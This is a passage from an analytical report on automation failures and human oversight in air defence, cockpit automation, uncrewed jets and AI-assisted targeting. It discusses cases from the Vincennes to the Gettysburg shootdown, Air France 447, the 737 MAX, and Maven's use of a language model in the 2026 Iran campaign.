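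The battery could query only the encrypted Mode 4 because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault that its crew did not know about. The inquiry thought a power failure had most likely caused the fault, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during its mission. It listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have helped if a power failure had silenced both modes.

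Over-trust also played a part. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had doubted the classification and waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they would have risked being hit if the target had been a real missile.

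In a separate incident, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and bombed a radar. An error by automated air defence can therefore also mislead the aircrew it threatens.

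The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the three incidents. Its full report is classified, so the crew's display and decision time are less well documented for the F/A-18 incident than for the Tornado incident. According to SpaceNews, which cites the public summary, the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor combat identification and the inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors.

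The panel called the deficiency "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

### Army and Navy practice

Giving the operators more authority would not necessarily have prevented the Patriot shootdowns. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The operators had formal control, but training and doctrine encouraged them to accept the software's label.

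Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis to separate the effect of such habits from that of the equipment. The two systems offer similar levels of automation.

| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Separate rules for IFF queries, identities and false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
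| Software selects threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time when a ballistic missile is approaching. Critics faulted Patriot training for relying on rote drills instead of exercising operators' judgement. According to the CSET researchers, success in the 1991 Gulf War further encouraged operators to trust the system.

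The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can identify it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual told them the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning. The CSET study therefore describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

But that manual also told sailors that if time was short and the correct IFF reply did not come, they must assume the contact was an enemy. A sailor who followed this rule would treat a missing reply as grounds for presuming a threat, even while doubting the equipment. A Patriot crew could reach the same decision by trusting the software, so giving people a larger role does little good if their fallback rule is the same as the machine's.

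The comparison is also too small to show which approach is safer. It covers one naval accident in 1988 and three Army incidents in 2003, and it relies on a Navy manual written after the Vincennes accident. The services also had different tasks and encountered different numbers of friendly aircraft. An approach suited to fast ballistic missiles may be dangerous among returning fighters.

### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

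In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two aviators ejected after they saw the missile turn towards them, and both were rescued. About a minute later, the crew of another Super Hornet saw a second missile steer towards them. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet.

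The Gettysburg had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier and its escorts. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, does not specify whether software or a sailor made that identification, or how long the captain had to decide. The Houthi attack had begun earlier than the crew expected, hours after the carrier group's first strike on Yemen.

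Several sources that could have shown the jet to be friendly were failing. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours and days. The ship's IFF sometimes showed old returns, omitted replies or failed to match them with tracks from the network that combines several units' radar data.

The radar picture was also incomplete. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D, which monitors the airspace for the carrier group, was overhead but had trouble with its radar.

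The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. That affected how they should have interpreted a missing reply. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of hostile after silence = odds before × P(silence | hostile) / P(silence | friendly).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one hostile missile for every 20 friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply to IFF signals. If the equipment displays 98 per cent of friendly replies, silence raises the chance that a track is hostile from about 5 to 71 per cent. If it displays only half of them, the chance rises to 9 per cent. If it displays none, the chance stays at about 5 per cent. A crew that does not know its IFF has failed can therefore treat silence as strong evidence that a track is hostile when it is no evidence at all.

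The same problem arose in the earlier cases. The Patriot crew did not know the Tornado's transponder was faulty. The Vincennes crew took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostile intent, although Fogarty later concluded that its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency.

Better coordination might have made up for some of the Gettysburg's faulty equipment. The cruiser commanded the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and had returned three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning the previous day's strike on Yemen. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aviators conflicting information. The cruiser's crew was confused about what it was firing at, and people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

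The investigators held the captain responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". They also recognised that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation, which his team could not help him correct. The Navy relieved him of command a little more than a month after the shootdown.

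A Navy officer told TWZ that the software fault behind the IFF problem existed "across the board", so a second ship with the same software would have been a weak check on the first. Another officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot them down. Both accounts may be true, since a fighter on patrol can be part of a country's air defences, but they raise different questions about automation.

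If a missile battery fired, investigators would need to know how its software classified the three tracks and whether the operators received IFF replies. If a pilot fired, they would also need to know what his radar showed, whether he saw the aircraft himself and what ground controllers told him. The three losses could mean that one mistaken belief carried over from target to target, or that a single fault affected all three identifications.

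Central Command's attribution and the newspaper's report can't replace an investigation. Without published findings on the display, the crew's beliefs and the time available, classifying the case as over-trust, disregarded data or missing data would be a guess, so it should not count as evidence for or against automation.

### Classifying the failures

| Case | Main failure | What else contributed |
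|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Disregard of correct data | A military code attached to the wrong aircraft |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong and missing data | Training to fire early and trust the system |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong classification, with over-trust likely | Poor identification and little sharing of sensor data |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Missing and wrong data | Missed procedures and failed communication |
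| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these shootdowns is a pure case of over-trust. In Skitka's experiment, students followed wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no correct reading to check against the wrong label, a missing reply seemed to confirm that label, and they had no direct link to the headquarters that might have corrected them.

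The classification also depends on who counts as the operator, because data that the person who fires lacks may be available to someone else in the organisation. The Patriot crew could not see that the system's classification criteria were too broad, but the people who approved those criteria could have compared them with Iraq's weapons. The Gettysburg's watch team did not know about the IFF failure, but others aboard had seen the equipment fail repeatedly.

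### Rules that investigators could read

None of these cases is known to have involved a learned system. Patriot used programmed criteria, and the Aegis functions that the CSET study describes also follow preset rules. TWZ's account of the Gettysburg mentions software faults but no learned model. The type of software involved in the Kuwaiti case is unclear.

Much of the evidence still applies to learned systems. A learned classifier that uses IFF replies can also misread a silent transponder, and its operators may have just as little time. Its label might pass through several people before it reaches the person who fires, as the F-14 report did on the Vincennes, and gain credibility at each step without anyone checking it.

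Finding the cause of a mistaken shootdown would be harder with a learned model. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A learned model has no list of criteria to check, so investigators would have to replay the sensor data, changing one input at a time to see when the label changed. They could do this only if the battery had recorded its data and kept the exact version of the model, which engineers might have replaced within hours, as in the F-35 test.

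A learned system might also prevent some of these mistakes. Software trained on recorded air traffic could learn that a steady climb along an air corridor is typical of an airliner, and might have warned the Vincennes crew. But military aircraft in the Gulf sometimes used the same corridors. The crew also had a correct altitude reading that it did not use, so a correct warning would have helped only if someone had noticed and believed it.

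### What a list of disasters leaves out

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Suppose crews accept 9,000 threat labels without checking them and make nine mistaken shootdowns, then check another 1,000 labels and make three. Three quarters of the mistaken shootdowns involve unchecked labels, even though the rate is higher for checked labels (0.3 per cent) than for unchecked ones (0.1 per cent).

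Even those rates would not prove that checking is harmful, because crews may check only the hardest cases. The example shows why an analyst who reads only accident reports can mistake a common practice for a dangerous one.

Looking only at the mistaken shootdowns leaves out Patriot's successes. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Fox News reports that the panel that criticised Patriot's autonomy also called its performance a "substantial success". Operators who distrusted every label Patriot assigned might have spared the two aircraft but let some of those missiles through.

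An analyst cannot calculate an error rate from the nine missiles and two aircraft alone. Working out how often Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for threats would also require the number of friendly aircraft that flew past its batteries. To measure how often crews caught wrong labels, the analyst would need the cases in which somebody held fire and the aircraft landed safely, which rarely lead to a public investigation.

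Military recordings could fill part of this gap. Fogarty's team used the Vincennes' tapes to reconstruct each recorded console action in the crucial minutes. The Navy officer quoted by TWZ said that more than 30 American surface warships have taken part in recent sustained combat operations. A random sample of their recorded engagements, including the uneventful ones, would be much better evidence than another collection of accidents for estimating how often crews accept wrong labels and reject correct ones.

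A list of mistaken shootdowns also leaves out crews who wrongly held their fire. One example is the crew of the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi jet attacked by mistake in May 1987. The US military then revised its rules of engagement to emphasise that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the main influences on Rogers' decision to fire at Flight 655 the following year.

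## What does cockpit automation show about pilots who rely on it?

Airliner crashes usually leave better records than mistaken shootdowns. Flight recorders store instrument readings, the pilots' control inputs and their conversation, so investigators can often tell whether a crew trusted the automation, misunderstood it or did not know it was acting. Except for the car's vision software, the automation in the accidents below followed programmed rules.

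### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the software disconnected the autopilot. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in turbulence.

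| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

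A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot at the controls raised it instead, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. When the continuous stall warning began, he raised the nose again. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it.

The crew failed to act on a correct stall warning, so they were not trusting the automation too much at that moment. BEA found that crews who had lost their airspeed readings in earlier incidents also tended to treat stall warnings as false. Turbulence can briefly set off the warning when the aircraft is in no danger, and BEA thought this could make pilots less likely to believe an alarm they almost never hear.

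The cockpit made the stall harder to recognise. The software discards its measurement of the wing's angle when the measured speed falls below 60 knots, and the stall warning needs that measurement, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The cockpit displayed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the software had detected it.

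Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at about 10,000 feet and knowing that a stall was coming. The industry's safety planning nevertheless assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure, which meant that designers and regulators relied too much on the pilots as a backup.

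### Lost skills and skills never learned

Kahn and colleagues, in their CSET study, report a concern that Airbus's approach to cockpit automation had made pilots dependent on it and so eroded their skills. The Air France 447 crash is ambiguous evidence for this, because its pilots may never have acquired the skills they lacked.

The flying records show how little hand-flying practice a long-haul pilot can get. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying logged 368 hours, 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each take-off and landing (an assumed figure), he did so for less than three hours in total, or under 1 per cent of his flying time, and never at cruising height.

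BEA also cites an internal Air France review, which followed several accidents and other events. The review found that the flying abilities of long-haul pilots, and of pilots trained from scratch for the airline, were "sometimes poor". It also reported a loss of general aeronautical knowledge and a weak grasp of what was happening when systems failed. These findings cover both manual skill and cognitive skill, which is the ability to work out what the aircraft is doing and what to do next.

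The review is weak evidence that automation caused pilots to lose skill. BEA's summary gives no test scores, so it does not show how much skill they had lost or why. A better study would test the same pilots over several years, or compare pilots with different amounts of manual practice, and score how well they handle the aircraft separately from how well they diagnose problems. Both handling and diagnosis failed on Air France 447, where the pilot flying moved the stick from side to side to control the roll and the crew did not understand that a fast climb at that height would use up their speed.

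### The 737 MAX and the single sensor

On the A330, the software compared its airspeed sources and gave up control when they disagreed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept acting on a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. It lowered the nose automatically when the sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air too steeply.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS relied on data from a single sensor, which was faulty, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots,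 maintenance*.

Over-trust is a poor explanation, because Boeing had not told the pilots about MCAS. The flight manual and crew training did not mention it, according to Newser's *737 max sensor faulted in lion air crash*, and Boeing assumed that pilots would know how to respond if the nose dropped without a command. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Kahn and colleagues quote, examined the two accidents and a third flight that landed safely. The pilots responded differently on each flight, and their responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard ratings.

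Business Jet Traveler's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* reports that, besides the design, the investigators blamed weak oversight by American regulators, poor coordination between the pilots and maintenance lapses. The Lion Air jet had similar problems on its previous flight, but that crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault. Likewise, the crew of the Gettysburg did not know that others aboard had seen the ship's IFF fail.

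Comparing several sensors can expose a faulty one, but Air France 447 shows that detecting a disagreement is not enough. If software switches itself off when its sensors disagree, the crew must interpret the same bad readings in less time than the engineers had.

### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Kahn and colleagues use these accidents to compare how Airbus and Boeing divide authority between pilot and software. Both manufacturers try to keep an aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Airbus sets hard limits, so in normal operation the software blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside the envelope. Boeing sets soft limits, which means the aircraft warns the pilot, who can override the warning and exceed the limit.

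Hard limits protect against pilot error but also stop a pilot who has a good reason to exceed them. Soft limits let the pilot decide, even when the pilot is confused. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently safer and that either can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it clearly.

In each accident, the aircraft did not behave as its manufacturer's design philosophy would lead a pilot to expect. When the A330 lost reliable airspeed data, it also lost the hard limit that protected it from stalling, just as the pilots took over. The pilots also got less warning through the stick. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds height while slowing down has to pull back more and more. In its degraded mode, the A330 could slow into a stall without any pull on the stick, and BEA thought this might have contributed to the crew's failure to recognise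 the danger.

MCAS moved the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilot, even though Boeing called the pilot the final authority. Pilots could override it, but Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have broken another Boeing principle, to design for what crews already know from training and experience.

The accidents cannot show which philosophy is safer, because they differ in sensors, training and certification as well as in who had authority. Kahn and colleagues also do not compare accident rates. Designers of uncrewed combat jets must still make the same choice about whether an operator can order a jet past its limits, and whether those limits still apply after a sensor fails.

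### A driver with nothing to do

Supervising automation for a long time creates a different problem from having to take over suddenly, and the clearest example comes from a car. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In Autopilot's first fatal crash in the United States, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues write that the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

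People can be this inattentive even when they know the system's limits. Weeks earlier, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, had written that he missed motorway exits under Autopilot because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He added that this was not a recommended use.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part, and concluded that the design of Tesla's Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts, extra checks and suspension for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. By April 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether the update worked.

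Without knowing the distance driven, we cannot tell from thirteen crashes whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. But the findings fit the laboratory evidence that people look less at a task when automation seems to be handling it. Military operators will have more training than car owners, but they may have long periods with little to do, as in the four-hour test flight that one person supervised from the ground.

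### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reverses these roles. The software monitors the pilot and pulls the fighter up if it is about to hit the ground.

The computer compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain heights. It also keeps predicting the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and then pulls up hard. It takes control only when further delay would bring that path within a safety margin of the ground.

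A simplified calculation for a dive towards flat ground shows how late that is. The height the aircraft needs is roughly

h = vt sin θ + r(1 − cos θ) + margin, where r = v² / [(n − 1)g].

Here v is the aircraft's speed, θ the dive angle, t the time to roll upright, n the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is that lost during the pull-up, which follows a circle of radius r.

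Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright and pulls up at 5 g. It loses about 190 metres in the roll and 210 in the pull-up, so with no safety margin the system would act at about 400 metres, about three seconds before impact. A pilot who pulls out of the same dive at 600 metres would never notice the system.

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. The first save came during a steep strafing attack, when the system "kicked on at the very last possible second", the programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. In another save, an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the F-16 upright and recovered it.

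The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The counts probably differ because the two pages date from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, but their counts are more believable than most claims about prevented accidents, because a pilot who had not begun to pull up three seconds before impact would probably have died without the system.

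According to the laboratory, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, so the possible benefit is large. The laboratory projects that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes, but the number of saves cannot confirm this without the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The number of saves would also rise if pilots flew more recklessly because they expected to be rescued.

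### Why pilots have reason to trust it

Auto GCAS has one narrow task, preventing ground collisions. It acts rarely because the design rules quoted by Air Combat Command require it to activate only when necessary for that task. A system that often interrupted safe low flying would give pilots a reason to switch it off. Its activations are also easy to check, because the pilot can see how close the ground was and engineers can use the recorded flight path to work out whether the aircraft would have hit it.

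These features are not enough by themselves. MCAS also had a narrow task, and pilots would rarely have expected it to act, but it pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. One faulty sensor could set it off, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed. Fighter pilots know about Auto GCAS and can override it, as Defence Blog notes.

Combat identification lacks most of these advantages. Software that labels every track acts constantly, and the pilot may never learn which labels were wrong. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, whereas a false hostile label can lead to an attack that kills the crew of a friendly aircraft. The success of Auto GCAS therefore strongly supports automating a last-second escape, but it is only weak evidence that pilots should trust automated identification.

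### An assistant in a Learjet

A trial at the US Air Force Test Pilot School is closer to decision support that uses learned software. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes an iPad assistant that searches checklists and manuals when something goes wrong. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on passages it finds in a set of documents.

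Twenty-four pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The researchers wanted to know how it affected the pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of hard-to-interpret failures. They staged more dangerous failures in a simulator at Stanford. One student on the test team said the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and which follow-up questions they asked under pressure.

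In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and no results paper appears to have come out by the autumn. The trial is evidence that pilots can use such an assistant in flight, but not yet that it helps them. If most pilots flew without the assistant first, any improvement in the flight with it could come from practice alone.

The trial can measure over-reliance only if the assistant was sometimes wrong. Even if all 24 pilots each saw one wrong answer and rejected it, the true acceptance rate for wrong answers could be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Test pilots also learn to look for faults in new equipment, so other pilots might accept more wrong answers.

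Missing steps may be harder to notice than the invented answers Stanford's team worked to reduce. A checklist with one step missing can still look complete, as did the strike plan that made no allowance for cloud. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The agents left out steps across repeated runs, and sometimes followed general flying knowledge when the aircraft's handbook required something else. Searching the right handbook should help with the second problem.

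*LeRAAT* (2025), which describes an earlier advisory tool for pilots, lists human review among the tool's safeguards, with pilots as the final authority. Human review protects the aircraft only if the pilot has the time and knowledge to find the mistake. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that pilots in a German research project wanted to know why a system recommended an action and what its limits were, so that they could check it against their own experience. Pilots can make that check when they have several minutes to choose a diversion airport, but it is much harder during a failure that leaves them seconds.

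Air forces are already testing such assistants on operational aircraft. *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (Anews, 2026) reports that one called Murdock spent 20 hours aboard three operational KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026. The article relies on a statement from the manufacturer, Beacon AI, and gives no measurements of how Murdock affected the crews. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, called the technology promising but said in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that the industry "has a long way to go" before pilots will accept it.

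### When an opponent chooses the moment

An opponent can time the jamming of a sensor or data link to a fight, unlike the ice that blocked the Airbus's probes. Suppose an aircraft flies 1,000 hours, of which 10 are in combat. A random failure has a 1 per cent chance of happening in those 10 hours, but nearly all the failures an opponent causes will happen then. The peacetime failure rate per flight hour is therefore a poor guide to how often crews will have to take over in a fight.

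An opponent can also exploit false alarms, without having to fool the identification software. If brief, harmless stall warnings made airline pilots less likely to believe a real one, repeated jamming that does no damage might lead operators to dismiss the warning that matters.

Auto GCAS has an easier problem than a system that identifies enemy aircraft, because terrain does not move and is not disguised. It still depends on knowing where the aircraft is, so false navigation signals could in principle make it compare the flight path with the wrong terrain. Engineers can reduce that risk by checking the position against other instruments, such as a radar altimeter. They have no reference as fixed as a terrain map for checking the identification of an enemy aircraft.

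Fighter pilots fly by hand far more than long-haul crews do, so automation probably threatens their manual flying skills less than their ability to build a picture of the airspace from raw radar returns and radio reports. Operators of uncrewed jets may never have flown those jets by hand. If the software returns control to them because the jet's sensors disagree, they will need a simple action that is safe even if they don't know what is wrong, such as flying a heading and height agreed before take-off.

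## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

Unlike a pilot with Auto GCAS, an officer who approves a target or an engagement usually cannot quickly tell whether the software was right, because a wrong recommendation looks much like a correct one. Air forces still present human approval as the main safeguard on software that recommends targets or flies uncrewed jets.

A reviewer needs time to examine a recommendation, information that did not come from the machine, the skill to judge that information, and the authority to refuse. The share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops is roughly

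t × i × s × a.

Here t is the chance that the reviewer has time to check, i the chance that independent information then reveals the error, s the chance that the reviewer understands what it means, and a the chance that a refusal takes effect. If all four are 95 per cent, the reviewer stops about 81 per cent of errors. If independent information reveals only a quarter of the errors and the other chances stay the same, the reviewer stops about 21 per cent. More time, training and authority could raise that to 25 per cent at most.

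The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had the authority to hold fire, but little time and almost no independent information.

### Reviewing 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors and another catches 20 per cent. Each also rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations.

| Review | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations discarded | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
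|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 10 | about 48 | 1.1% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 40 | about 48 | 4.2% |

These catch rates are invented, but rates in experiments have ranged from about a third among Skitka's students to more than nine in ten among the West Point cadets.

The better reviewer rejects about 88 recommendations and the other about 58. A commander who only counted rejections would have trouble telling them apart, since both seem to be using their judgement. But 46 per cent of the better reviewer's rejections are justified, compared with 17 per cent of the other's.

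Whether a review does more good than harm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The better reviewer stops 40 errors and discards about 48 good recommendations, so the review is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. For the weaker reviewer, a wrong approval would have to do almost 5 times as much harm. On a quiet patrol, where a wrong approval could destroy an airliner, even the weaker reviewer is probably worth having. During a missile attack, a wrong rejection may also kill people, so the weaker reviewer could do more harm than good.

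### When everyone checks the same false record

A second person adds little protection against an error in data that everyone uses. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from a false record, such as an outdated database entry, and that the software made the other 20 mistakes itself from good data. Reviewers who consult the same record will find nothing wrong with the 30. If F is the number of errors from the false record, M the number of the software's own mistakes, c the share of those mistakes that each reviewer catches, and k the number of reviewers, then the number of errors that get through is

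F + M(1 − c)^k.

When c is 80 per cent, one reviewer lets 34 errors through and three reviewers let about 30 through. If all 50 errors were the software's own, three independent reviewers would let through fewer than one on average.

Extra signatures can make matters worse if they raise confidence. An officer who sees that an analyst, a lawyer and a planner have all approved a target may treat their approvals as three independent pieces of evidence, even if all three relied on the same database entry. On the Gettysburg, several sailors could have checked the IFF display without learning that the equipment was dropping replies.

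### One pilot and several uncrewed jets

A fighter pilot who supervises uncrewed jets has to review their requests while flying and fighting. If n jets each send a request every T seconds on average, and each review takes r seconds, the reviews take up a share nr/T of the pilot's time. If each jet sends one request a minute and each review takes 10 seconds, that share is two thirds with four jets and one third with two.

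The average also understates the problem, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. Even if they arrived at random, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the other three jets sent a request during any 10-second review. In a real fight they would cluster more, since a single group of approaching aircraft could prompt all four jets to send requests at once.

A lack of independent information may limit the pilot's ability to catch errors more than a lack of time. One reason to use uncrewed jets is that they can fly ahead with their sensors on while the crewed fighter keeps its own radar off to avoid detection. The pilot then sees the target only through the jets' reports, which their software has already labelled. A report from a second jet is a useful check if that jet has a different sensor or a better view, though less so if both jets run the same recognition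 model.

Pilots may also lack the skill to spot the machine's errors, at least for now. The test pilot who wrote in War on the Rocks found no guidance in the draft manuals on how to tell a clever manoeuvre from a fault. A pilot with the authority to refuse may still hesitate to do so, because the jet may lose its shot or come under attack while the pilot takes a second look.

### The dispute over tethering

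The Air Force has changed its mind about how closely people should supervise these jets. Browne and colleagues report that in early 2023 its leaders wanted the jets to operate "untethered with a high level of autonomy". By late 2024 the leaders wanted "tight control" through line-of-sight radio links. Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said a jet that lost contact would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight".

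Browne and colleagues call this arrangement tethering and consider it a retreat. The original reason for autonomy was that an opponent would jam communications, but a tethered jet needs communications to be useful. They also argue that supervising unreliable jets would use up attention that pilots need in combat. Simulator studies may have hidden this demand on attention because the simulated wingmen had perfect information and behaved well. Browne and colleagues ask how many of the studies behind the Air Force's plans assumed jets that needed no tether.

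Their other objection is that the controlling aircraft becomes a prize target. If a pilot controls n jets, and another controller can take over each jet with probability h, then shooting down the pilot removes on average

1 + n(1 − h)

aircraft from the fight. With four jets and no handover, one missile removes five aircraft. If handover works three times in four, it removes two. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the network, and Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this relationship is understudied.

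The Air Force argues for tethering because it has promised that a person will make every decision to shoot. That person needs a working link to the jet, and a short link is harder to jam. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a signal from a fighter 20 kilometres away arrives 100 times as strong as the same signal from 200 kilometres away. All else being equal, a jammer would need 100 times as much power to drown it out. A nearby pilot may also have seen the target with a separate sensor, which a distant operator could not. Returning to base after losing contact takes the jet out of the fight, but it prevents the software from choosing targets alone.

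Both sides lack the most useful measurement, which is how many errors pilots make while supervising uncrewed jets in a fight. Public accounts of the F-22 pilots' flights with uncrewed jets, and of the four-hour flight with a single operator on the ground, do not include workload figures. Even a low workload on those flights would be weak evidence about combat, because the pilots were not defending themselves. A better trial would give the same pilots zero, two and four uncrewed jets in otherwise identical fights, show them some false tracks, and count both their wrong approvals and their mistakes in flying their own aircraft.

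### Maven and the first day of the Iran campaign

The largest recent use of AI decision support in an air campaign was in the US war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

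US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier claim that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

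The strikes' pace of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long reviewers had to check each target. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that Central Command had built its target list over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers, and that reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of reviewers is not public, but if 20 had split 1,000 targets and each worked 12 hours, they would have had about 14 minutes per target.

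Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day shortened the time available to finalise targets. The time Maven saved in drawing up target lists was therefore not necessarily spent checking them.

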